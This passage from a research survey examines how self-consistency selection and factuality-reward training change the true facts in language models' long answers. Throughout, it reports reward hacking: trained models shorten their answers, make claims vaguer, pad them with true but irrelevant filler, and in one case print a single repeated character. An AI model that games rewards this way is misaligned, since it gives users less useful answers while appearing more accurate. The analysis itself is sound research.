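The two methods that return a whole sample changed the number of true facts much less. SE-SL had slightly lower recall and higher precision than greedy decoding on all six models. We might expect the lower recall from a score that averages over claims. USC had lower precision on all six. Cheng and colleagues found that USC tended to return the first sample in the prompt instead of comparing the samples properly. This almost arbitrary choice may partly explain why it changed the number of true facts so little.

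### Why the rewritten answers lost facts

The most likely explanation is that FSC and SE-RG drop true facts that only some of the samples mention, as in the invented example. Integrative Decoding may avoid this problem because each of its inputs prompts the model for another full answer, so a fact missing from one sample can still be probable under that input if the model knows it. Both explanations are inferences from how the methods work, since Cheng and colleagues report totals and do not trace individual facts from the samples to the final answer.

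Rewriting itself may cause some of the loss. Self-reflection prompts the model for factual information, not for what the samples share, yet it lost about as many facts as FSC on Llama 3 and GLM-4. A small model that has to condense several long documents may write a shorter one. FSC can also keep details that most of the samples omit. In an example from Wang, Li and colleagues, its summary of a news story about the tennis player Andy Murray includes the claim that he met his fiancée at the US Open in 2005, which appears in only two of the five samples. On a set of short news summaries, GPT-4 rated FSC's version best in 54% of cases, compared with 26.5% for USC.

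Integrative Decoding also increased agreement with the samples without losing facts. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement on a separate task, in which models list five achievements of a computer scientist. Integrative Decoding's answers agreed most with the samples on all six models. For Llama 3, they scored 0.68, compared with 0.63 for both FSC and an ordinary sample. Llama 3's accuracy on this task rose from 26.6% with greedy decoding to 42.0% with Integrative Decoding.

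However, counting facts would not show whether those answers had become less specific. In one example about the software engineer David Parnas, greedy decoding produced three false achievements, including a named criterion for modular software and a debugging technique. Integrative Decoding produced five achievements, all true, but one was just the general claim that he had been instrumental in advancing software architecture theory. A single example chosen by the researchers cannot show how often this happens.

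### Pooling claims from many samples

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, provide a cleaner test of what filtering by agreement removes. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped similar sentences, and counted the sentences in each group. One method took a single answer and kept only the sentences whose group met a size threshold. The other, Atomic Self-Consistency (ASC), used the same threshold but took a sentence from every group that met it, whichever answer the sentence came from. For prose answers, the model rewrote the selected sentences under both methods, so rewriting alone cannot explain the difference in results.

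On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers each, ChatGPT's ordinary answers contained 37.1% of the reference answers. Filtering a single answer lowered this to 36.2%, while ASC raised it to 44.1%. In all eight combinations of four datasets and two models, filtering lowered the share of reference information and ASC raised it.

Only part of this gain came from agreement. Merging the same number of randomly chosen sentences reached 41.5% on ASQA, probably because the merged answers contained more material. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, random merging left recall at 13.8%, the same as ordinary answers, while ASC raised recall to 20.5% and precision from 21.4% to 23.0%.

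SE-RG also pools claims, and it did better in its original tests than on LongFact. Wang, Song and colleagues asked Llama 2 models for biographies, which contained about 15 to 20 facts each. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SE-RG reduced the average number of facts from 16.8 to 14.9 but raised accuracy from 53.2% to 67.7%. Multiplying these averages gives about 10.1 correct facts per biography, up from 8.9. The same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model gives an increase from about 12.6 to 13.4.

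These results suggest that rebuilding an answer from agreed claims need not remove information. The researchers sorted claims from ten samples into as many groups as the average sample had facts, which helped keep the new answer about as long as the old ones. A strict threshold could still leave too little material. When the larger model had to find support for a claim in all the other samples, only 11.3 claims remained on average, and the final answers became less accurate.

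*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) directly varies how many samples must agree. Its method, ConGrs, lines up five samples word by word, and a second model groups differently worded passages that mean the same thing. ConGrs then keeps the passages that occur in enough samples and joins them into an answer, or declines to answer if only fragments remain. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 72B on biographies of 100 people. The last two columns multiply the published counts by the share of prompts answered, assuming those counts exclude unanswered prompts.

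| Method | Prompts answered (%) | True facts per prompt | False claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 97 | 18.6 | 8.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 96 | 18.7 | 7.7 |
| ASC, two of five samples | 97 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| ASC, three of five samples | 88 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| ConGrs, two of five samples | 92 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| ConGrs, three of five samples | 85 | 14.8 | 2.5 |

Requiring agreement between two samples removed about a third of the false claims and hardly changed the number of true ones. Requiring three removed more false claims but also removed about a fifth of the true ones from ConGrs's output. On the other two large models, ConGrs also changed the number of true claims by less than one at the lower threshold and reduced it at the higher one. The people for whom ConGrs produced no biography mostly had poor original samples, with an average factual precision of 31% at the lower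 threshold.

ASC and ConGrs both keep the longest wording in each group, whereas DRAG returns only what the samples have in common. Choosing the longest wording helps preserve detail, but it could also keep a detail that only one sample supports if the grouping is too loose.

### Returning the most typical answer

Minimum Bayes risk selection, the second method in the table, returns the sample most similar to the others. *CCS* (2026), which applies this idea to radiology reports, gives the score for sample i out of N as

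sᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ U(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The sum runs over the other samples, and U measures how well two reports agree, for example in their wording or medical findings. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that with ordinary text, the method can only choose an existing sample, because there is no practical way to calculate an ideal average of several texts. The method therefore cannot combine facts from different samples, but it keeps every fact in the sample it picks.

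A typical answer may be as detailed as any other. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, the answers chosen by minimum Bayes risk contained about as many true facts as an average sample on all three large models. Chen and colleagues report that USC with PaLM 2-L raised the share of informative answers on TruthfulQA to 99.0%, from 94.6% for a randomly chosen sample.

They also found that picking the most detailed summary worked better than picking the most consistent one. On government reports, a random summary scored 38.5 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference. The most consistent summary scored 40.2, and the one the model picked as most detailed scored 42.4.

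The clearest loss from choosing a whole sample is in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026). They generated 32 reports for each chest X-ray and measured how well the chosen report identified medical findings, using F1, which combines precision and recall. On the IU-Xray dataset, F1 over 14 findings rose from 0.55 with greedy decoding to 0.58 with minimum Bayes risk using word overlap as U. But on five of those findings, F1 fell from 0.07 to zero, meaning the chosen reports did not correctly identify a single case. Two other versions of the method also scored zero on these five.

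Greedy decoding had already found few of these cases, and on a second dataset, F1 for the same five findings rose slightly. The loss on IU-Xray probably occurred because few of the sampled reports mentioned these findings, so the most typical report left them out. When Zhao, Tang and colleagues instead chose whole reports with a score that used the X-ray image and was fitted to labelled examples, F1 for the five findings was 0.27. Some samples therefore contained the correct findings, but the agreement scores favored reports without them.

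## Training a model on its own agreement

Training on an agreement score changes which claims the model generates, unlike selecting among samples it has already generated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) offer the clearest comparison in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, because they trained some models with an agreement score and others with a score based on Wikipedia, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

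### One training method with two scores

FactTune starts with several answers to each prompt. In one dataset, these are ten short biographies of each of 296 people. In the other, they are six answers to each of six questions per medical condition, for 150 conditions. FactTune scores the answers and pairs those to the same prompt that have unequal scores. It then trains the model on these pairs with DPO, using the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

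GPT-3.5 first splits each answer into atomic claims. FactTune-FS then uses factual precision as the score, with Wikipedia as the reference. FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") needs no reference:

1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. The claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, for example, becomes a question about which instrument he plays.
2. Llama-1 7B answers the question 20 times.
3. Software groups equivalent answers, and the share in the largest group is the claim's confidence.
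4. The average confidence of all the claims is the answer's score.

The researchers took these samples from Llama-1 even when training Llama-2, so only the Llama-1 results come from a model trained on its own agreement. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response. "Before" means the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled answers or, for Llama-2-Chat, the chatbot as Meta released it.

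| Model and task | Before | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 correct, 12.16 incorrect | 10.59, 2.94 | 14.81, 3.75 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19, 5.19 | 11.31, 2.06 | 17.06, 2.00 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 19.03, 6.41 | 20.91, 4.84 | 19.94, 4.06 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.75, 6.31 | 12.31, 6.88 | 10.88, 4.50 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.75, 6.75 | 11.41, 4.80 | 12.53, 3.47 |
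| Llama-2-Chat, medical questions | 9.63, 5.50 | 10.34, 5.69 | 9.38, 5.25 |

On Llama-1 biographies, FactTune-MC removed about three quarters of the errors and almost a quarter of the correct facts. FactTune-FS removed nearly as many errors and added a correct fact per biography. FactTune-MC still removed far fewer correct facts than random deletion would have. It cut the number of claims by about half, and deleting that many at random would have removed 6.6 correct facts and 5.8 incorrect ones per biography, whereas FactTune-MC removed 3.2 and 9.2.

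Under FactTune-MC, the number of correct facts fell in three rows and rose in the other three. On medical questions, Llama-1 produced more correct and more incorrect facts, and its precision barely changed (63.0% to 64.2%). Llama-2-Chat's biographies contained more correct facts and fewer errors, and the increase in correct facts was larger than under FactTune-FS.

Small design choices also affected the number of correct facts per biography, which ranged from 10.6 to 13.7 as Tian and colleagues varied how they grouped the sampled answers and turned the groups into a confidence score. Part of this range may be noise, since the test set contained only 59 people. Human fact-checkers confirmed that FactTune-FS raised the share of correct facts in Llama-1's biographies from 58.2% to 84.6%, but they did not check FactTune-MC.

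### Which claims a confidence score favors

Both scores are averages over claims, so neither penalizes omitted facts. But this cannot fully explain why FactTune-MC produced fewer correct facts on biographies, because the FactTune-FS score doesn't penalize omissions either, and FactTune-FS produced more correct facts in five of the six rows.

The two scores differ when the model adds a true claim that it is unsure of. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, eight of them true, with an average confidence of 0.80. The model then adds another true claim with a confidence of 0.4. The Wikipedia score, which measures factual precision, rises from 0.80 to 0.82, while average confidence falls to 0.76. Adding a true claim never lowers the Wikipedia score, but it lowers the confidence score whenever the model is less sure of that claim than it is of the others on average. Training on confidence therefore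 discourages the model from including facts it knows poorly, even when it gets them right. This follows from the formulas and is consistent with the biographies, but Tian and colleagues did not test whether it explains them.

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that FactTune-MC also never compares the claim with the sampled answers. If a biography gives the novelist's birth year as 1961 and all 20 samples give 1958, the claim still gets a confidence of 1.0. The score therefore measures whether an answer keeps to questions that the model answers consistently.

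Vaguer claims can lead to easier questions. In the birth-date example, giving only the year the novelist was born would change the question and raise the claim's confidence from 0.4 to 0.9. In a more extreme case, from the instructions Tian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the claim that menopause is a time in a woman's life becomes "Menopause is a time in whose life?" Another example in the instructions turns a claim about a symptom of breast cancer into a yes-or-no question. But vagueness doesn't always help. The claim that LeBron James is one of the best players in the NBA becomes a question about where he ranks, which could draw many different answers.

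It is unknown whether the trained models learned to exploit this, because Tian and colleagues counted facts without measuring how specific they were. They describe the tuned models' responses as "somewhat terser". In one example, the FactTune-FS biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani gives his full date of birth and his net worth, while the FactTune-MC biography gives only the year of his birth and omits his net worth. But the FactTune-MC biography of the director Greta Gerwig dates her film *Lady Bird* to 2012, which is specific but five years too early.

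### Adding up agreement instead of averaging it

Chen and colleagues designed a score that does penalize omissions. Their method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to each prompt and groups similar sentences, as Atomic Self-Consistency does. Each sentence in an answer adds 1 to the score if its group has at least two members and subtracts 1 if it stands alone, so leaving out a sentence that recurs in other answers lowers the score by 1. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair for DPO.

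If an answer has k sentences and a share f of them recur, its total reward is k(2f − 1). For a given f, a longer answer scores higher if more than half of its sentences recur and lower if fewer than half do, so the reward should make a consistent model write more and an inconsistent one write less.

The results fit this prediction. The table shows the approximate number of correct claims per answer before and after training, calculated by multiplying the published number of claims by factual precision.

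| Model and task | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, LongFact | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
| Llama-3 8B, biographies | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

Phi-3's original biographies had an average total of −5.61, so most of their sentences did not recur. In the training pairs, the preferred answers were shorter than the rejected ones for Phi-3 and longer for Llama-3.

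Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain in precision. When Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3 to prefer its shortest answers, its biographies shrank to 10.6 claims, but precision was only 42.8%, against 41.7% for the original model and 51.8% with ACPO. Making the agreement requirement stricter, with three sentences in a group instead of two, cut the biographies from 67.1 claims to 48.7 and lowered precision to 50.4%. Chen and colleagues explain that consistency is easier to maintain with fewer facts.

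In a second round of training, the average total agreement score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, while precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, a drop the researchers attribute to overfitting. The biographies also grew to an average of 80.5 claims and contained more errors.

ACPO's effect on specificity is hard to predict. ACPO groups sentences by the similarity of their embeddings, and two sentences that differ only in a birth date may well be grouped together. A model would then gain little by making the date less specific, but it would also get credit for both dates, even though they contradict each other.

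### Rewarding similar outputs or predictable tokens

Splitting answers into claims is slow, and several methods avoid it. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models to prefer common final answers to mathematics and logic problems, and left texts without a single final answer, such as summaries, to future work. For translation and summarization, *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 outputs, scored each by its average similarity to the others, and used the highest and lowest as a DPO pair, after discarding outputs that fell outside the largest group.

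This training improved most results, though by very different amounts. On news summaries, ROUGE-L rose from 16.44 to 20.69 for Qwen 7B and from 20.68 to 20.72 for Llama 8B. Because ROUGE-L compares a summary with a reference, a model that began omitting most of the content would probably have scored worse, but the score would not reliably reflect a shift from "22 March 1958" to "1958". A model has less room to leave things out when translating, since the source text determines what the output should contain.

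Other rewards use token probabilities. Answer length affects these rewards just as it distorts uncertainty scores, so a model can raise its reward by changing the length of its answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tested the log probability of a whole answer as a reward on Qwen2.5 3B, and both the length and the accuracy of the model's answers dropped sharply. Dividing by the number of tokens removed the bias toward short answers but introduced a bias toward long ones.

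Token entropy can also be summed or averaged. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low average entropy across an answer's tokens. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds the entropies up, which penalizes long responses as well as uncertain ones. Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length but still rewards predictable tokens. In one experiment in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, a model trained to minimize entropy ended up printing the same character regardless of the prompt, so its output was almost perfectly certain but carried no information.

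*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains mathematically why such rewards depend heavily on the starting model. They make already likely outputs more probable, so they help when those outputs are good. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that the effect of minimizing entropy depends on how uncertain the model was at the start, and that minimizing it can eventually cause overconfidence and worse reasoning.

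Results on open-ended text are just as uneven. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, minimizing entropy raised the ROUGE-L score of Llama 3B's news summaries from 7.23 to 20.69. But Llama 8B's score for translation from German fell from 20.22 to zero on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation.

### Shorter answers with higher accuracy

A semantic-entropy reward has shortened answers without an obvious loss. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. These models predict a complete answer at every step and sometimes replace a correct one with a wrong one. On grade-school mathematics, LLaDA 8B had the right answer at some step for 80.5% of problems but finished with it for 68.5%.

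The researchers calculated the semantic entropy of these intermediate answers and used GRPO to reward low values. The reward therefore measures agreement between the stages of one answer, not between separate samples. With answers limited to 128 tokens, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.2% on grade-school problems, from 23.8% to 30.6% on competition problems, and from 21.5% to 38.6% on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers evaluated the model every 100 training steps and reported the best result.

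The trained model also used fewer tokens per answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the answer has fewer chances to change between steps in a shorter text, but they did not test this. In these tasks, the final answer has only one level of detail, so the model can shorten its text only by cutting working or padding.

The method depends on the model already being right often. On Sudoku, fewer than 5% of the intermediate answers were correct on average. The entropy reward raised accuracy there at the two shorter output lengths but lowered it from 5.5% to 3.3% at the longest.

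### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also keep its doubtful claims but label them as doubtful. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer, and rewards scores that match an outside fact-checker's verdict. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to give a confidence score for each atomic claim, and can use these scores to decide which claims to keep.

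This removes some of the pressure to say less, because a doubtful claim with a low score does better than the same claim with a high one. It doesn't remove all of it. *LoVeC* uses a logarithmic reward. If a claim has probability p of being true and the model states exactly p, the expected reward before scaling is

p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Under a logarithmic confidence reward, a perfectly calibrated model's expected reward for a claim with probability p of being true is −0.69 when p is 0.5 and −0.06 when p is 0.99. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore get a higher reward by making only claims that are almost certain. *LoVeC* combines the confidence reward with others, including one for informativeness, to preserve the quality of the text.

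### Rewarding facts the model can already express

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, add a direct reward for coverage, the share of a prepared list of facts that an answer contains. To build the list, the original model answers each question eight times, and software extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of about ten facts. The method, KLCF, does not consult Wikipedia again during training, but it is not pure self-agreement because the claims on the list were selected using Wikipedia.

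A verifier marks each fact on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing. Three rewards follow:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

truthfulness = the average score of all the answer's claims

The truthfulness scores come from a separate model trained on the claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. Like FactTune-MC's confidence, the truthfulness reward is an average and does not penalize omissions, so the recall reward penalizes them instead. GRPO trains the model on a weighted sum, with half the weight on truthfulness and a quarter on each of the other main rewards, plus smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length.

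Li and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5 14B. In the table, recall is Recall@32 for LongWiki, a set of Wikipedia-based questions, and Recall@64 for LongFact. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's LongFact answer to the original model's, based on factuality and comprehensiveness.

| Reward | LongWiki recall (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongFact recall (%) | LongFact precision (%) | Win rate (%) |
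|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 68.5 | – |
| Model's own estimate that its claims are true | 49.8 | 56.7 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 8.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| Checklist only | 67.8 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 95.0 |
| Full KLCF | 68.1 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 |

The second row is the clearest example of a certainty reward making open-ended answers uninformative. The model judged its own claims, and training on those judgments reduced the number of supported claims in a LongFact answer from about 39 to 15 while raising precision by 3.3 points.

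Li and colleagues also trained a different version of the model with the certainty reward from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, which favors token distributions that are far from uniform. LongFact recall hardly changed (40.3% to 39.7%) and precision rose from 76.0% to 77.4%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 41.5% of comparisons.

Li and colleagues conclude that the truthfulness reward alone severely reduces recall. This holds on LongWiki, where recall fell by almost half. On LongFact, however, recall was lower than with full KLCF but slightly higher than for the original model. The judge preferred the original model's answers in most cases, although the trained model made more supported claims with fewer errors. The added claims may have been too general to be useful, but counting claims cannot confirm this.

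None of these studies of open-ended text measures specificity directly, and KLCF's recall reward only partly protects it. "Born in 1958" does not contradict a checklist entry with the full date, so the reward penalizes the lost detail only if the verifier marks that entry as missing. Claims outside the checklist affect only the truthfulness average, where vague claims are safe.

Li and colleagues print one pair of answers, about the lawyer Amal Clooney, and it contains both kinds of change. Training corrected her date of birth, her Oxford college and the university where she took her master's degree. It also made the answer several times longer, and much of the new text is general, such as the statement that she often speaks at international forums, conferences and universities.

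## Rewarding verified claims

A model that consistently repeats a mistake can earn a high reward for agreement among its answers, but not from a checker that compares its claims with a good outside reference. However, such a checker can check only the claims an answer contains, so the model isn't penalized for leaving a fact out or making it vaguer.

FactTune-FS, which used Wikipedia as the reference, usually increased the number of correct facts, but it trained models on a fixed set of answers. Under GRPO, a model writes new answers throughout training and each one gets a reward, so any type of answer that scores well without being useful can become steadily more common.

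### Averaging support or requiring all of it

A reward scheme can score an answer by the average support for its claims, or reward it only if every claim is supported. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences with one claim each, and each claim independently has a 0.9 probability of being supported. The table shows how three changes would affect the reward under each scheme.

| Answer | Expected precision | Probability that every claim passes |
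|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Only five of them | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| All 20, plus 20 obvious true claims | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| All 20, each made coarse enough to be certain | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shortening the answer doesn't raise its expected precision, but it makes a perfect result almost five times as likely. Adding obvious claims raises precision but not the all-or-nothing reward. Making claims less specific raises both.

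If a GRPO group contains equal numbers of 5-sentence and 20-sentence answers, about five in six of the answers that pass will be short. The model then becomes more likely to write short answers, even though its individual sentences are no more reliable.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested an averaged reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, training Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering factual questions. Before GRPO, they generated ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on the answer to each question that had the highest factual precision. This raised average precision on six benchmarks from 45.0% to 55.9%, but cut the number of supported claims per answer by about a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5.

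The reward for GRPO has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported by web search results. R is 1 if a judge picks the answer over one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. During training, the original model is also the judge. The researchers set the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

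The first part is almost the same as factual precision. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also penalizes very short answers. A single correct claim earns 0.5, ten correct claims earn 0.91, and an answer with 40 correct claims out of 50 earns 0.78. Under ordinary precision, the answer with one correct claim would score higher than the answer with 50 claims.

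The second part rewards detail, and its effect depends heavily on λ. Suppose a model could write ten claims, each with a 0.95 probability of support, and another 30, each with a probability of 0.80. The expected value of F/(T + 1) is 0.86 for the ten safest claims and 0.82 for all 40, so this term alone is higher when the model leaves out 24 correct facts to avoid six errors. With the second part included, the short answer still scores higher at λ = 0.01 (0.89 versus 0.85), but the long answer scores higher at λ = 0.1 (1.17 versus 1.10).

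Chen and colleagues trained the model with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
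| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained on precision and detail made 15 more supported claims than the original and about half as many unsupported ones, but the judge preferred its answers in little more than a third of comparisons. The researchers found that the model had improved both counts by making general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

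In an extreme case from an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. If the answer contained one true claim about Wildes and 40 about the law, F/(T + 1) would be 0.98, compared with 0.5 if the model had stopped after the claim about Wildes.

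Adding relevance to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, with one fewer supported claim and a 1.6-point drop in precision. The relevance term lowers the reward for an answer about the wrong subject, though it does not identify which facts are missing. When the researchers raised the weight on detail to 0.1, the number of supported claims rose to 44.2 and the win rate fell below 50% again.

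### Why the answers did not shrink

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision leads to shorter, less detailed answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than 50. Their own GRPO results don't show this. With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40.

The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also notes that this formula favors more claims when precision stays the same. But the effect is strong only for very short answers. At a precision of 0.75, going from 20 claims to 40 adds less than 0.02 to the reward. So the formula better explains why the model did not limit itself to one or two safe facts than why the number of supported claims grew so much. General statements are a likelier cause of that growth,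 and they would also account for the lower win rate.

The warning does fit the fine-tuning stage, where the number of supported claims fell. Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO and expected the same problem, since removing false statements usually makes an answer shorter. They therefore required the preferred and rejected answers to differ in length by no more than 10%. The resulting model made 25.7 supported claims with a precision of 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, so controlling length evidently did not keep the answers useful.

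Even with the relevance reward, detail increased much more on some benchmarks than on others. The number of supported claims hardly changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) or on FAVA, another set of information-seeking questions (30.7 to 30.8), but it rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of especially hard prompts. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark on which the judge preferred the original model more often, giving the trained model a win rate of 47.1%. This pattern could mean that the trained model fills gaps in its knowledge with general facts, or that it became better at recalling obscure facts but worse at presenting them.

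In a pair of printed answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a fatal riot, and gave a false number of annual emergency visits. The trained model left these out, added the hospital's address, and kept the claim that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city. It also padded its answer by saying that the hospital had adapted "to the needs of the city and the advancements in medical science", which would be true of most old hospitals.

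No people rated these answers. Chen and colleagues cite a cost of about $4 to check one long response by hand. They used different judge models for training and evaluation to reduce the risk that the trained model had merely adapted to one judge.

### A shorter independent run

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the GRPO stage with about a tenth of the original steps, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual requests, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 and from 20.0 to 18.1, respectively. The run was too short to show that the original gains were wrong, but it does show that the formula's slight preference for longer answers does not guarantee more supported claims.

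The team also examined how much reward an answer can get by changing the subject, as when the biography of Kubota Beisen turned into an account of Japanese art. A similar answer, about garden designers in general instead of the designer Diego Suarez, scored 0.93 for precision. Relevance adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so a biography that stayed on the subject and got half its facts right would have received far less than this answer did.

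The reward does not seem to have caused such filler in this shorter run. Filler appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and in 36% to 46% of the biographies from each of the other models that wrote full answers. But it affected the comparison with the original model. On the general requests, the trained model's precision was slightly higher than the original's when all claims were counted (62.4% against 61.8%) and slightly lower when only relevant claims were counted (47.1% against 49.1%).

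The size of the problem is uncertain because a language model classified the claims as relevant or irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 claims themselves. Where they agreed with each other, they judged 99% of the claims the model had kept to be relevant, but only 55% of those it had removed to be irrelevant. The true amount of filler is therefore probably lower than the automatic estimates.

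### Paying only for fully supported answers

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an all-or-nothing reward and directly measured what the answers left out. The study trained Qwen3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs (here called the DeepSeek model). Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, and half were ordinary user requests. The prompts with documents came from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose reward for long answers included a penalty based on how relevant and dense their information was.

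A language model labels each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support. The strict reward, G, is 0 if even one sentence is unsupported or contradictory, and 1 otherwise.

Training Qwen on G almost doubled the share of fully supported answers, from 0.214 to 0.412. The average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Rubric coverage, the share of items on a checklist of wanted information that an answer contains, fell from 0.459 to 0.334.

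The DeepSeek model lost more, with its factual sentences falling from 19.4 to 8.6 in the main results. The results for separate benchmarks give 8.9, but they seem to have two of the rewards swapped relative to the main results. In early runs with this model, the answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The drop of more than half occurred even with that penalty in place.

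### How much of the gain came from writing less

Qwen's averages combine four benchmarks with very different results. On FACTS Grounding, where a model answers from a supplied document, the strict reward cut the number of factual sentences from 9.5 to 4.6 and coverage from 0.60 to 0.43. On LongFact, the answers lost about three of their 23 factual sentences, and coverage barely changed (0.25 and 0.27).

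The largest drop in coverage, from 0.39 to 0.04, came on biographies written without a source text. The strict reward probably did not cause this drop, because coverage on these biographies fell below 0.05 under every reward Wang and colleagues tried. Without this benchmark, Qwen's average coverage would have fallen only from 0.48 to 0.43.

For biographies written with a source text, the measured change in coverage depends on the judge. Coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.68 according to Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 0.36 to 0.53 according to GPT-OSS. The published figures average the two judges' scores.

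FACTS Grounding is the clearest case of a model improving its support by writing less. The original Qwen wrote 9.5 factual sentences per answer, and 44% of its answers were fully supported. If errors were independent, each sentence would have about a 0.92 probability of being supported, and cutting the answers to 4.6 sentences of the same quality would raise the share of fully supported answers to about 67%. After training, the share was 81%. By this rough estimate, about three fifths of the improvement came from writing fewer sentences and the rest from writing more reliable ones.

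### Paying for required information

Detail rewards count supported claims without regard to which ones the reader needs. Wang and colleagues instead gave each question its own rubric, a list of required and optional points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list, and GPT-OSS merged the two into one of at most 25 points. The coverage score C is

0.8 × (required points covered / all required points)

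until the answer covers every required point. After that, C is

0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points)

and it stays at 0.8 if the list has no optional points. Suppose the rubric for the novelist has four required points and two optional ones. An answer with three required points gets 0.6, even if it also covers both optional points. Covering all four required points earns 0.8, and each optional point then adds 0.1.

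This resembles the checklist in KLCF, but Li and colleagues built theirs from supported facts that the original model had produced. A rubric written by other models can require information that the trained model doesn't have. The formula for C doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so rewarding only coverage gives a model an incentive to guess.

The next table shows the five rewards and the results for Qwen. F is the number of supported sentences, and R is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model. CL-bench uses checklists to score answers to tasks based on supplied context. The creative-writing column shows how often a judge preferred the model's writing over a fixed competitor's.

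| Reward | Fully supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
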